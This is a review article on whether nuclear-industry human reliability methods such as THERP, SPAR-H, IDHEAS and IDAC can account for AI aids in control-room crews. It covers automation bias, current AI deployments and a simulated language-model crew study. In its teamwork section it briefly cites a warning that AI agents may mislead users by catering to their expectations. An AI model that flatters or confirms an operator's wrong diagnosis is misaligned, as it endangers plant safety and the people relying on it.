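# Human-AI teaming in safety-critical operation: do human reliability methods built for crews transfer to AI teammates?

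## Operating crews, human reliability analysis and AI aids

In safety-critical operation, human-AI teaming means that people and AI systems share work in plants where a mistake can kill, mainly nuclear power stations but also refineries and chemical works. Most of these systems are AI aids, which are software that informs or advises the operators but leaves the action to them. Some writers call such software an "AI teammate".

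Since the 1970s, the nuclear industry has used human reliability analysis (HRA) to estimate how likely operators are to fail at a task. The developers of HRA had in mind crews of people who talk to one another, catch one another's slips and share roughly the same understanding of the plant's state. An AI aid that diagnoses a fault or finds the right procedure takes over part of a crew member's work, but it may not communicate, catch slips or share that understanding the way a colleague does. Regulators use HRA results when they judge whether a plant is safe enough, so it matters in practice whether those results are still sound for crews that include AI.

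### Who does what in a control room

Job titles differ between countries and companies, but a US plant with one pressurised-water reactor is a fair example. Federal rules require at least four licensed people on shift, two senior operators and two operators. The senior operators are the shift manager, who is responsible for the whole shift, and the unit supervisor, who directs the control room. The other two work at the panels. The reactor operator handles the control rods and the cooling water around the core, and the balance-of-plant operator handles the steam generators, the pumps that feed them and the turbine. These people are the crew. Field operators elsewhere in the plant open valves and start equipment by hand when the control room asks.

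In an emergency, the unit supervisor reads the procedure aloud one step at a time and does not operate the controls. If a step calls for a reading, an operator finds the instrument and reports the value. If it calls for an action, the operator repeats the instruction, waits for the supervisor to confirm it, acts, and reports how the plant responded. A shift technical advisor, usually an engineer, works through a separate set of checks, such as whether the core still has cooling and whether the containment is intact. At least one other person therefore has a chance to catch any one person's error.

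The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created the advisor's post after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, the crew misread the plant's condition and cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core partly melted. Nobody shut the block valve behind the relief valve for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived suggested it. Several people can share the same mistaken understanding of a plant's condition and then check each other's work against it.

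### From a human error to a plant's risk

HRA analysts work out how people can fail at the tasks that matter, such as by starting a pump too late or choosing the wrong procedure. For each failure, they estimate a human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task in a defined context. The HEPs go into a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), called a probabilistic safety assessment in many countries, which models a plant's accident sequences and their probabilities.

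When a reactor loses its main feedwater, the water that the steam generators boil to carry heat away from the core, it shuts down automatically. Radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, so auxiliary pumps should also start automatically. If they fail, the steam generators can boil dry within tens of minutes, and the crew has to cool the core by opening relief valves on the reactor's cooling circuit and pumping in cold water as hot water escapes. Operators call this feed and bleed, and the core overheats if they start it too late.

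Some round figures, chosen for illustration, show how the HEP enters. Suppose that main feedwater fails once in ten years, that the auxiliary pumps fail on one demand in 10,000, and that the crew fails to start feed and bleed in time on two occasions in a hundred, an HEP of 0.02. The PRA multiplies the three:

0.1 per year × 0.0001 × 0.02 = 0.0000002 per year

That is one damaged core in five million years from this sequence, and a full PRA adds up thousands of sequences. The calculation treats the crew as one more component with a failure rate, so an HEP of 0.2 would raise the result tenfold, as would auxiliary pumps that failed ten times as often.

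Many methods start from a base HEP for the type of task and adjust it with performance shaping factors (PSFs), which are conditions such as stress, training or available time that raise or lower the HEP. For example, doubling a base value of 0.01 for a diagnosis to account for high stress gives 0.02. Choosing such a multiplier can be hard. Feed and bleed, for instance, pours radioactive water into the containment building, so a crew that understands the plant still has reasons to put it off. At Davis-Besse in Ohio in 1985, a crew that had lost all feedwater held back from feed and bleed and got the auxiliary pumps running again in time.

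### How an aid can lead a crew wrong

An AI aid in the same control room could contribute to two kinds of crew error. If the aid gives no prompt for feed and bleed, a crew that has come to expect prompts may let the steam generators run dry. This is an omission error, a failure to act because the machine gave no prompt. If the aid instead recommends one more attempt to restart the auxiliary pumps, the crew may comply even though the gauges already show that feed and bleed is needed. This is a commission error, which means following a machine's wrong advice despite available contrary evidence. Either error can result from automation bias, in which people use a machine's output instead of searching for evidence themselves and so adopt its errors.

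A related idea, over-reliance, means relying on an aid more than its actual accuracy warrants, and under-reliance means relying on it less. An operator who always follows an aid that is right 99 times in 100 will make an error about once in every 100 uses, but relying on the aid may still be sensible if the operator would make more errors searching without it. A single bad outcome is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance. To show over-reliance, an experimenter has to know how accurate the aid is and how well the same people do without it.

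How much room an aid leaves for these errors depends partly on its level of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does, from offering information to acting unless someone stops it. The NRC has one scale for automation in general, in its guidelines for reviewing control-room interfaces (NUREG-0700), and another for AI. *Human Factors Review of AI-Based Autonomous Operation in Nuclear Power Plants* (Han and Kim, 2026) compares the two roughly as follows.

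| Automation in general | AI |
|---|---|
| 1. Manual: operators perform every task | 0. No AI |
| 2. Shared: the machine performs some tasks | 1. Insight: AI gives guidance that does not affect plant safety, security or control |
| 3. By consent: the machine acts when operators direct it to, and they watch closely | 2. Collaboration: AI makes recommendations that could affect safety; a person vets them and carries them out |
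| 4. By exception: the machine runs the process until particular situations arise; operators approve critical decisions | 3. Operation: AI decides and acts under human oversight |
| 5. Autonomous: operators monitor and, where they can, provide backup | 4. Fully autonomous: no reliance on people |

The two scales match only loosely. At the third step of the general scale, the machine moves the valve after a person agrees, whereas under "collaboration" the person moves it after the machine recommends doing so. Han and Kim point out that at the bottom of the table, people are still expected to monitor the plant and step in during an emergency on the general scale, but not on the AI scale. AI aids belong to "insight" and "collaboration". Han and Kim expect that as AI matures, errors in direct operation will become rarer but cognitive errors will become more likely, including automation bias and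 reduced situation awareness (perceiving what is happening in the plant, understanding it and anticipating what comes next). They offer no measurements to support this, and there are few experiments that could supply them.

### Inside and outside the control loop

A level of automation describes how a task is divided, but not whether the task can harm the plant in the next few minutes. A second distinction is more useful for that. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) uses a picture of the control loop to separate functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time from those that don't. Andreas Bye is chief scientist at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, home of the international Halden research project on control rooms. His paper responds to an NRC conference session in March 2026, *Me, Myself, and AI*, whose premise was that AI is redefining the boundaries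 of operation. Bye argues that the industry should draw the boundaries first, then use them to decide what it requires of the AI.

At the centre of Bye's diagram, a controller reads the level in a tank and adjusts a valve. Around it is the safety loop, which shuts the plant down if something goes wrong. The outer ring is the crew, which reads the plant through screens and alarms and acts on it through controls. Bye places AI aids at several points in this ring. One could filter alarms, which arrive in floods during a disturbance, before they reach the operators. Another could suggest a diagnosis, and a third could guide the crew through its procedures. Bye also draws a box that bypasses the control room, for AI that runs the plant while operators can at most interrupt it.

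Maintenance planning, searches through old event reports and defence against cyber-attack all take place outside the control loop. The people who use AI for these tasks are mostly engineers and other specialists, who usually have time to question an answer before it affects the plant. Regulators also require less of these tools.

An AI aid used outside the loop can still affect operation in two ways. First, an engineer who accepts a wrong AI analysis may leave a fault in a pump that nobody discovers until the crew needs the pump. HRA analysts already classify human failures that precede an accident and lie hidden until then as type A failures, and Bye reports that many analysts discuss whether these will come to dominate. Second, a search tool built for engineers becomes an aid inside the loop once operators take online advice from it, and Bye would then hold it to the requirements for control-room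 advisory systems.

### What plants use in late 2026

Nearly all of the 94 US reactors were offered AI during 2026 and most adopted it, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The best-known product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), became available to the whole fleet in August 2026. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US plants inspect one another, sponsors the project (Austin, 2026, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*), and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) manages it. Atomic Canyon, a California start-up, builds the software. It trained its models on public NRC documents, and NIVA adds the industry's own material, such as operating records and corrective procedures for equipment, according to Axios's *The nuclear industry has a new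 AI tool* (2026).

*Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes the two assistants that NIVA began with. One answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The other searches records of past events by meaning as well as keyword, and lets users ask follow-up questions about them. Staff across the industry tried both for six months before the launch. Both assistants search documents, so they are outside the plant's control loop.

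A third assistant, for troubleshooting, is closer to being in scope. Austin's slides describe its output as "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions". The slides listed the module for the second quarter of 2026, but in August it was still in development, with a pilot due later in the year. It is in scope if a shift consults it while a component is failing, but not if engineers use it to plan a repair over several days.

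Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions at nuclear plants in the short or long term, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026). Even if he is right, an operator could act on a wrong diagnosis from an AI aid, and the plant would suffer the same harm as if AI had made the decision.

Much else in commercial use also lies outside the loop:

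- Diablo Canyon in California has had Atomic Canyon's document search since November 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024).
- Nuclearn, a competitor with more than 65 US partners by its own count, helps plants file paperwork and look up how they solved earlier problems. It is also adding AI to operator training simulators, as Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports.
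- Southern Nuclear's employees have built their own assistants for maintenance and performance reviews, which Burkett described in *AI at work* (2025).
- In South Korea, the state operator's AI monitors 12,387 pieces of equipment at 26 plants for early signs of failure, according to Asia Business Daily's *Detecting Nuclear Power Plant Anomalies with AI*. Nuclear Engineering International reports a similar system at unit 4 of Russia's Beloyarsk plant.

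The clearest case inside the loop is an operator support system that Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, launched at unit 6 of the Novovoronezh plant in July 2025, as www1.ru's *Predicts events in 30 minutes* (2025) reported. In *Development and validation of the interactive unit start-up procedure*, Tuchkov, Povarov and colleagues say a main reason for developing it was that control-room operators were overloaded with data. The system covers 360 process systems and about 200 interactive procedures, and it forecasts how an event will develop over the next 30 minutes. Operators used to work through readings from more than 12,000 sensors with long technical documents, but now they see instructions on a screen. According to Rosatom's *Novovoronezh NPP Launched AI-Based Unique Digital Operator Assistant*, the system entered trial operation at Novovoronezh. Rosatom has since launched it at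 the Kursk II plant and built it into the first unit at Rooppur in Bangladesh.

Rosatom uses the term AI freely here, introducing the system as "OISS or, as they say today, artificial intelligence". How much machine learning it contains matters little to an HRA analyst, who has to ask what a crew does when the system's forecast or instruction is wrong. Rosatom says the system significantly improves safety, but its announcement cites a lighter information load as evidence and gives no error rates.

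Other work inside the loop is still research. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports that Argonne National Laboratory has combined its fault-diagnosis tool, PRO-AID, with generative AI that explains the findings to operators in plain words. Kang and Lee, of South Korea's Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology, propose emergency procedures that adapt to the state of the plant, so that operators don't have to search for the relevant steps.

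Some projects go further and would take tasks away from the crew. Engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in an experiment (Patel, *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, 2026). Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker Nvidia are preparing PROMETHEUS, a demonstration of an autonomous reactor under AI control, according to POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026). The trade-promotion council CCPIT reports that the Chinese reactor builder CGN says its new safety-grade control system integrates AI models. If those models take part in safety functions, they are part of the safety loop, which Bye considers unready for AI.

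### Structure and numbers

Whether HRA transfers from crews to AI aids depends on both the structure of the methods and their numbers. The structure includes how a method breaks a task into steps, which PSFs it lists, and how it treats a second person's check as a chance to recover from a first person's error. An AI aid may fit into that structure, perhaps with some new PSFs, and Bye thinks that methods which start from the human role can still serve. However, the base values and multipliers come from records, simulator runs and expert judgement about people working with people and with conventional instruments. A method whose structure suits an AI aid could therefore still produce a wrong HEP.

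Bye contrasts an AI that answers correctly 94% of the time with nuclear process control, which requires failure rates of around one in a million. No crew meets that standard either. The crew in the feed-and-bleed example had an HEP of 0.02, which can be acceptable in a PRA because other barriers must fail before the crew has to act. If that crew had a diagnostic aid with 94% accuracy and followed it blindly, the crew would go wrong six times in a hundred, three times as often as before. A crew that accepted every correct answer and caught every wrong one would almost never misdiagnose the plant. Data from all-human crews cannot show where a real crew would fall between those extremes.

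## How human reliability methods represent a crew

HRA analysts can choose among dozens of methods, which differ in how much of a crew they describe. The least detailed represent colleagues only as a chance that somebody will notice an operator's mistake, while the most detailed simulate each crew member on a computer. THERP, SPAR-H, IDHEAS and IDAC cover most of that range, and an AI aid would have a different place in each.

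### THERP: colleagues as a chance of recovery

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is the oldest of the four. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out in a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and Sandia National Labs published the final version in 1983. An analyst splits a task into steps and draws a tree with a success branch and a failure branch at each step. The analyst takes an HEP for each failure branch from the handbook's tables and adjusts it with PSFs, then multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results for the paths that end in failure.

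The tree represents other staff as recovery factors, which are extra branches where someone catches the error. The handbook puts the chance that an operator working through a long written checklist skips an item at 0.003. A second person who checks the work against the same list misses such a slip about one time in ten, so the chance that the operator skips an item and the checker misses it is 0.003 × 0.1, or 0.0003. A checker without written materials misses twice as many slips, while one who has to take an active part, for example by making a measurement, misses one in a hundred.

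Multiplying two crew members' error probabilities is only correct if the first person's error doesn't affect the second person's judgement. Colleagues often share a misunderstanding or take each other's word, so analysts choose a level of dependence, from zero to complete, and raise the second person's error probability to match.

For diagnosis, the handbook instead gives one HEP for everybody in the control room, which falls with time. The chance that they have not diagnosed an abnormal event is 0.1 after 10 minutes, 0.01 after 20 and 0.001 after 30. According to a companion table, the reactor operator is likely to be alone for the first minute. A senior operator joins after a minute, the shift supervisor within five and the shift technical advisor within fifteen. The senior operator's judgement depends heavily on the reactor operator's, but the supervisor and the advisor are more independent.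 The Three Mile Island accident supports this, since the person who suggested shutting the block valve had only just arrived.

An analyst could represent an aid in the tree in two ways. If the aid monitors the operator's actions and flags skipped steps, it takes the checker's place. The analyst then needs the probability that the aid misses a skipped step and the probability that the operator ignores the flag. Engineers can measure the first by testing the aid alone, but not the second. If the aid proposes an action for the operator to approve, the operator becomes the checker. The handbook's one-in-ten figure is for people checking other people's work, and an operator may check an aid less closely after seeing it be right for months. The diagnosis curve is harder to adapt because it has no separate terms for crew members that an analyst could change or add to.

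### SPAR-H: the crew inside a multiplier

SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis, is much quicker to use. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, report that both industry and regulators use it widely. The analyst starts from a base HEP, 0.01 for a diagnosis or 0.001 for an action, and multiplies it by eight PSFs:

HEP = base HEP × PSF₁ × PSF₂ × … × PSF₈

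The eight performance shaping factors (PSFs) are available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (including the control-room interface), fitness for duty and work processes. A multiplier of 1 means normal conditions. Values above 1 represent conditions that degrade performance, and some PSFs also have values below 1 for conditions that improve it.

With several bad PSFs the product can exceed 1, which no probability can. When three or more are negative, analysts therefore use a corrected formula, in which PSF stands for the product of all eight:

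HEP = (base HEP × PSF) / (base HEP × (PSF − 1) + 1)

For example, a crew with poor work processes (a multiplier of 2) might make a moderately complex diagnosis (2) under high stress (2). The product of the multipliers is 8, and the corrected human error probability (HEP) is 0.08 / 1.07, or about 0.075.

Teamwork falls mostly under that last factor, work processes, which covers communication, supervision, safety culture and management. For a diagnosis, its multiplier ranges from 2 for poor to 0.8 for good, so the quality of a crew's communication can change the HEP by a factor of 2.5 at most. NRC's *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* deals with checks by a colleague separately, in the fourth of its five steps, the adjustment for dependence. The fifth step sets a minimum HEP.

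None of the eight PSFs concerns advice from a machine, so an analyst would have to fit an AI aid into complexity or ergonomics. The result depends on whether the aid is right. A correct diagnosis on the screen might justify the multiplier for an obvious diagnosis, 0.1, which lowers the HEP from 0.01 to 0.001. A wrong one looks more like misleading instrumentation, for which the multiplier is 50 and the HEP 0.5. For an aid that is right 94% of the time, the weighted average is

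0.94 × 0.001 + 0.06 × 0.5 ≈ 0.031

That is three times the HEP without the aid. On these assumptions, the aid would have to be right more than 98% of the time to lower the HEP. The multiplier of 50 is probably too high, because the crew would still have accurate gauges, but SPAR-H has no value that fits better. An analyst who only rated the aid as a good interface would count the improvement and leave out the cases in which the aid misleads the crew.

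### IDHEAS: four functions within the crew, one between teams

The NRC developed its newest family of methods, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), to combine the strengths of the older ones. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, which the NRC published in 2021, describes the general framework. IDHEAS-ECA is a version for assessing particular events and plant conditions, and it comes with software.

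Both start from what people have to do mentally to complete a task. There are five such functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and interteam coordination. Each consists of smaller processes that rely on limited capacities such as attention and working memory. If an operator has to track more readings than working memory can hold, for example, the operator may miss a trend, and detection fails. The task fails if any function it needs fails, so the chance of a mental failure is

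P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)(1 − P₄)(1 − P₅)

where each P is the failure probability of one function and is zero if the task doesn't need that function. Analysts estimate separately the chance that the crew does everything right but runs out of time. Twenty PSFs, which the NRC calls performance-influencing factors, raise the probabilities.

The NRC defines the fifth function as coordination between separate teams, so it is a less obvious place for an "AI teammate" than it sounds. In the NRC's example, a director in the plant's technical support centre sends a field operator to check a symptom during an emergency. The operator reports by radio, engineers in the centre interpret the report and draw up a plan, managers elsewhere approve it, and the control-room crew carries it out. Failures of the fifth function are failures in this chain, such as a message lost between two sites.

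The NRC counts teamwork inside one control room as part of the other four functions. This teamwork includes mutual monitoring, shared situation awareness, leadership and conflict resolution. If an operator misreads a gauge and nobody notices, detection has failed. If the crew settles on a wrong explanation because a junior member keeps quiet, understanding has failed.

People and language models both mistake interteam coordination, the fifth function in IDHEAS-ECA, for teamwork. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, asked Claude Opus 4.1 to write an IDHEAS-ECA analysis of a ruptured steam-generator tube, an accident in which radioactive water leaks out of the reactor's cooling circuit. The model called the fifth function "Teamwork" throughout. Two experts on the method, who had co-written IDHEAS-G, corrected the name and added that a tube rupture typically needs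 no interteam coordination.

The term for the fifth function is often zero, so an AI aid modelled there could mislead the crew about the leaking tube without changing the HEP. An aid on the operators' desks has to be modelled in the four functions the crew performs together. Alarm filtering affects detection, a suggested diagnosis affects understanding, and a recommended action affects decision-making. The fifth function becomes relevant if the support centre uses AI to draft the plan it sends to the crew. Even there, the NRC lists decision support systems among the resources that teams use, along with displays and communication equipment.

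An analyst can represent the aid's quality through several of the twenty PSFs: the transparency of plant systems, the human-system interface, and the availability and reliability of information. Hildebrandt and Arigi's reviewers pointed out that PSFs in IDHEAS-ECA, unlike some in SPAR-H, have no positive state. A good aid can therefore cancel a handicap, such as information that is hard to find, but cannot bring the HEP below its base value.

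A new PSF for trust in the aid would conflict with the NRC's criterion that no factor should result from others, because trust results from training, the interface and past experience with the aid. The NRC also lists commission errors, which include following wrong advice, as a subject that needs more research in IDHEAS-G.

### IDAC: a crew made of simulated people

In the Information, Decision and Action in Crew context (IDAC) model, one computer program simulates the crew and another simulates the plant. The simulated operators include a decision maker, an action taker and a consultant. Each operator takes in information, decides and acts, then the plant responds and the cycle starts again. The operators also exchange information, so one member's misreading can spread to the others or be corrected by them. Analysts simulate the accident many times with different choices and delays to get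 a range of possible histories, each with a probability.

According to *Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025), a later version, Team-centered IDAC, also models how a crew divides its tasks and manages its errors. Of the four methods, IDAC is the most natural fit for an AI aid, because a programmer could add one more consultant that reads the plant data and sends messages to the others. Deciding what should drive the AI's behaviour is harder, because IDAC's operators respond to stress, fatigue, experience and other factors that describe people.

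Correa-Jullian and colleagues, including IDAC co-developer Ali Mosleh, examined those factors for a different pairing, a self-driving passenger vehicle and the remote operator who assists it from a control room. The table below sorts their main findings by how well each factor applies to the machine.

| Factor for a crew member | Counterpart in the vehicle | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings, equipment faults | The same conditions, such as weather, traffic and lost connections | Fits |
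| Task complexity | Computing demands and the difficulty of the manoeuvre | Fits |
| Skill | How well the vehicle perceives, decides and steers | Fits |
| Attention | How the system allocates its computing resources | Needs redefining |
| Alertness, fatigue, physical ability | "Resource availability": the state of the sensors, energy, memory and processing capacity | Needs redefining |
| Experience and knowledge | "System maturity": the data it has met, its test results and the range of conditions it has certification for | Needs redefining |
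| Bias | Distortions from training data, algorithms or sensors | Needs redefining |
| Risk tolerance | Safety margins and the confidence level at which the vehicle switches to a fallback | Needs redefining |
| Stress, sense of urgency and responsibility | None; risk tolerance stands in for them | No counterpart |
| Team cohesion, awareness of roles | None; they remain factors for the human | No counterpart |

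Factors that describe the situation carry over best, since a blocked road makes the job harder for whoever does it. Social factors hardly carry over, and communication falls in between. People can choose how to phrase a warning, but designers fix the format and content of the vehicle's messages in advance, so the quality of the exchange is what remains as the team factor. The study leaves open the question of who leads when several operators and vehicles disagree.

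Some of the redefined factors are loose analogies. Fatigue, for example, builds up over a shift and goes away with sleep, whereas a computer short of memory may fail at once and recover after a restart. A multiplier derived from tired people therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of a memory shortage. Correa-Jullian and colleagues propose no new multipliers, as their study is conceptual. They say that validation remains a challenge because few projects collect data on remote supervision.

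The roles are also the reverse of those in a nuclear control room, where an AI aid advises and the operator acts. The vehicle drives and the person advises it, for example by identifying an object or suggesting a route. The human-only factors matter more in the control room because a stressed operator makes the final decision.

"System maturity" may be the most useful idea for a plant. There have been so few real accidents that a diagnostic aid has to learn mainly from simulated ones, and its maturity depends on how closely the simulator matches the plant.

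The study also predicts no individual variation within a fleet, apart from differences in hardware, software and the policies behind them. HRA normally averages over crews that differ, so a mistake by one crew is weak evidence that another will make it. If twenty plants install the same aid, any blind spot in it is present at all twenty.

### One analysis or two

An analyst could leave the human part of the calculation unchanged and treat the AI as equipment. Bye leans this way because he thinks most modern methods start from the human and so still apply. Digital instruments and automation have already created new ways for operators to fail, which analysts must take into account. When Bye considers whether AI-based support adds more, he answers "Maybe not", because the person's role matters rather than how engineers built the machine.

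This is persuasive for the types of error. A crew that shuts the wrong valve on the advice of a rule-based program has failed in the same way as one that does so on the advice of a language model. But the frequency of the error may differ. Bye notes that some machine-learning systems can be relied on, up to a point, to give the same output for the same input, whereas language models can hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. Operators can learn where a predictable aid goes wrong and check it there. This is harder when the errors are less predictable, so the same failure mode may need a different HEP.

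An earlier paper that Bye co-wrote, *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024), is more cautious about traditional HRA. They studied adaptive procedures, in which software carries out some steps and control passes between the software and the operators as conditions change, and found two difficulties.

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses an event tree to show how an accident can unfold. If control can pass between the operator and the software, the tree may need a variant for each way of dividing the work. A ten-step procedure has 1,024 possible divisions if either could perform each step. Fernandes and colleagues suggest analysing every step as if people performed it, then adding selected variants.

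They think the other difficulty may be harder. Nobody knows how much an operator's workload and situation awareness change when the operator watches most of the steps instead of performing them. This also applies to AI aids, even those that only advise and never take control. An operator who has read the aid's summary all night may understand the plant less well than one who has read the gauges.

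Others would analyse the person and the machine together from the start. *AI Agents and Human Performance*, a blog post that Dominic Furniss wrote with help from Claude for the consultancy Human Reliability, shows how this could be done by extending SHERPA, a method for predicting errors from a list of task steps. The list includes the actions of both: the AI reports a deviation, the operator reviews its recommendation and accepts or overrides it, the AI makes the adjustment, and the operator monitors the result. The analyst then looks for failures of the AI, failures in the exchange between the AI and the operator, and flaws in the design of the whole system. The post provides a usable checklist but no probabilities.

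The crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 makes a better case for joint analysis. Jafarli and Al-Douri analyzed it in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* using Phoenix, a crew-based method with the same information, decision and action phases as IDAC. A faulty sensor led flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down repeatedly. The software was conventional automation, but an AI could cause the same kind of conflict between crew and machine.

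Jafarli and Al-Douri built a tree from the five tasks the pilots had to complete. They found eight human failure events and calculated a probability for each task. High stress and poor attention, for instance, raised the chance of operating the control column incorrectly from 0.00029 to 0.0008. The tree shows how the pilots could fail once the software had gone wrong, but not how often the software would go wrong. They conclude that analysts still have to define failure modes for AI, estimate their probabilities and integrate them with human reliability analysis.

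A PRA could supply the missing number from a separate analysis of the equipment, as Bye's approach would allow. In this crash, however, the sensor that gave the software false data also corrupted the captain's display and set off a continuous stall warning, which made it harder for the pilots to recover. An analyst who estimated separate probabilities for the software's error and the pilots' failure to recover, then multiplied them without allowing for this link, would have underestimated the probability of the accident. The same could happen in a control room if an aid and its operators relied on the same faulty instrument.

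### Do the methods miss team failure?

Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEAM-SimHRA* that HRA cannot model team failure, even in all-human teams, because it assigns fixed error probabilities to individual operators. They attribute accidents to interactions within the team, such as when junior staff keep doubts to themselves or a whole crew holds on to a wrong explanation.

They overstate the case. THERP's diagnosis curve covers the whole control room, IDHEAS treats poor interaction within a crew as a cause of failure in four functions, and IDAC, which their review of existing methods omits, simulates the exchange of information directly. Their case is stronger for SPAR-H, where a single multiplier can reflect a crew's poor communication but cannot show how an unspoken doubt leads to a wrong action twenty minutes later.

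Their alternative is a crew of three language-model agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2. A prompt gives each agent a role, a rank and typical behaviour under stress. In every round, the program reports the plant's state, and the agents reply in order of rank after reading everything said so far. The researchers simulated Three Mile Island in 15 rounds of about ten minutes each and the 1986 Chernobyl accident in 12 rounds of about two minutes each. Another agent then read the transcripts and scored five measures, including how long the crew took to reach the right diagnosis and how much dissent it suppressed.

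Xiao and colleagues simulated the Three Mile Island accident 30 times and the Chernobyl accident 20 times. They excluded eight runs because the score sheets were unreadable. Of the remaining runs, 10 of 23 for Three Mile Island and 10 of 19 for Chernobyl met all the criteria for resembling the real accident. Every run that fell short did so on the same measure, the share of incorrect procedural decisions, for which the scoring agent's values ranged from 0 to 100%. The successful Three Mile Island runs took an average of 134.8 minutes to reach the diagnosis, compared with 138 minutes in the real accident.

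That close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a hidden moderator read each round and sent private notes to agents that strayed from history. In the Three Mile Island runs, it most often intervened to stop agents from giving up the wrong diagnosis too soon. It also intervened when they began the recovery early or when a junior agent challenged a senior one. In pilot runs without the moderator, the agents found the answer substantially earlier than the real crew. They may well have recognised the accident, since the kind of text that language models learn from contains many accounts of it. The moderator therefore helped to produce the delay that the study counts as a success. It also helped to produce the suppression of dissent, which was 100% in all 42 valid runs.

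The choice of agents and their ranks are also wrong in places. The lowest-ranking agent at Three Mile Island represents George Kunder, who was the unit's superintendent of technical support and arrived after the accident had begun. No agents represent the two operators at the panels or the supervisor who suggested closing the block valve.

Xiao and colleagues compared their simulated crews only with the historical record of these two accidents, not with real crews in a simulator. Conventional HRA methods have been compared with real crews. In the International HRA Empirical Study, which the NRC summarised, analysts predicted how crews would perform in simulated accidents, and researchers checked the predictions against what crews did in the Halden simulator. The NRC later repeated the exercise at a US plant's simulator. TEAM-SimHRA has been tested only on outcomes its designers already knew.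 All of its agents play humans, so its results do not show how a crew would behave with an AI aid.

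## Teamwork and the jobs of a crew member

HRA analysts can credit a crew with good teamwork, but most of their methods leave open what good teamwork consists of. Psychologists who study teams are more specific. In *Is There a "Big Five" in Teamwork?* (2005), Eduardo Salas, Dana Sims and Shawn Burke reduced a large body of research to five components:

- monitoring one another's work, to catch slips while there is time to correct them
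- backing one another up, by helping or taking over when a colleague has too much to do
- adapting the plan when circumstances change
- leading, which includes assigning tasks and setting priorities
- team orientation, a willingness to put the team's goals first and take colleagues' views seriously

They added three conditions for the components to work together: mutual trust, a shared understanding of the task, and closed-loop communication. Control-room crews already practise closed-loop communication by repeating and confirming messages.

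*Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies of nuclear crews with similar findings. Successful crews monitored one another's activities, backed one another up, actively looked for errors and questioned procedures that did not fit. In simulated emergencies, crews did better when they talked more, reported changes they had seen in the plant and repeated instructions back thoroughly.

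Much teamwork happens as a by-product of technical work. An operator who reads a gauge aloud also tells everyone in earshot what it shows. If an AI aid takes over the reading, that benefit disappears unless somebody designs a replacement.

### The jobs one by one

Monitoring an operator requires knowing what the operator is doing, what the procedure requires and whether any difference matters. Software can handle the first two. A digital control system can log every command, and computer-based procedures already track the current step, so a program could flag skipped steps and would not be affected by fatigue. Judging whether a difference matters is harder. An operator who departs from the procedure may have made a slip, or may have realised that the step doesn't suit the situation. A colleague who knows what the operator is trying to do can often tell, but Joe and colleagues list difficulty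 anticipating intentions among the main weaknesses of mixed teams.

Monitoring also requires someone to object. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* that AI agents may be more compliant than people in a conflict, and may mislead users by catering to their expectations. A supervisor who types a wrong diagnosis into a chatbot could get support for it where a colleague would have disagreed. But designers could also make software raise doubts that a junior operator might keep quiet about to protect their career.

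Backing someone up means noticing that they are overloaded and taking some of the work. An AI aid can take over searching and calculating, but it cannot operate the controls or walk to a pump. A plant that removed an operator because an aid now read the gauges would lose help that the aid cannot give. The aid may also add to the load, because automation often interrupts at bad moments, whereas people time their interruptions by how busy a colleague is. For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed operators at the Dutch grid company TenneT dealing with overloaded lines. At the worst moments they sometimes watched a single set of bar charts, and information about longer-term issues got in the way. A long explanation from an aid at such a time would make things worse.

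When a crew member repeats an instruction back, the supervisor learns that someone who knows the plant has taken it in, and the rest of the crew hears the exchange. Confirming messages looks like the easiest job to automate because a language model can repeat an instruction word for word, which would catch a misheard pump number, but the supervisor would not get the same assurance. Only the person at the screen sees a typed question and its answer. An operator's click to confirm an aid's message shows that it arrived, but not that anyone understood it.

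AI has changed most in its ability to adapt since Joe and colleagues wrote that automation could not cope with situations outside its programming. A language model can at least propose something in a situation nobody foresaw. Engineers may still prefer a narrower aid for operational advice, because they can test a fixed set of answers but not every reply a language model might give. When none of the fixed answers fits, people have to improvise, perhaps with less practice than before.

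When an aid only advises, the supervisor formally remains the leader, but the order in which the aid lists alarms or options can influence the crew's priorities. The aid is a poor substitute for the rest of a leader's work, such as giving a hesitant operator the confidence to speak up.

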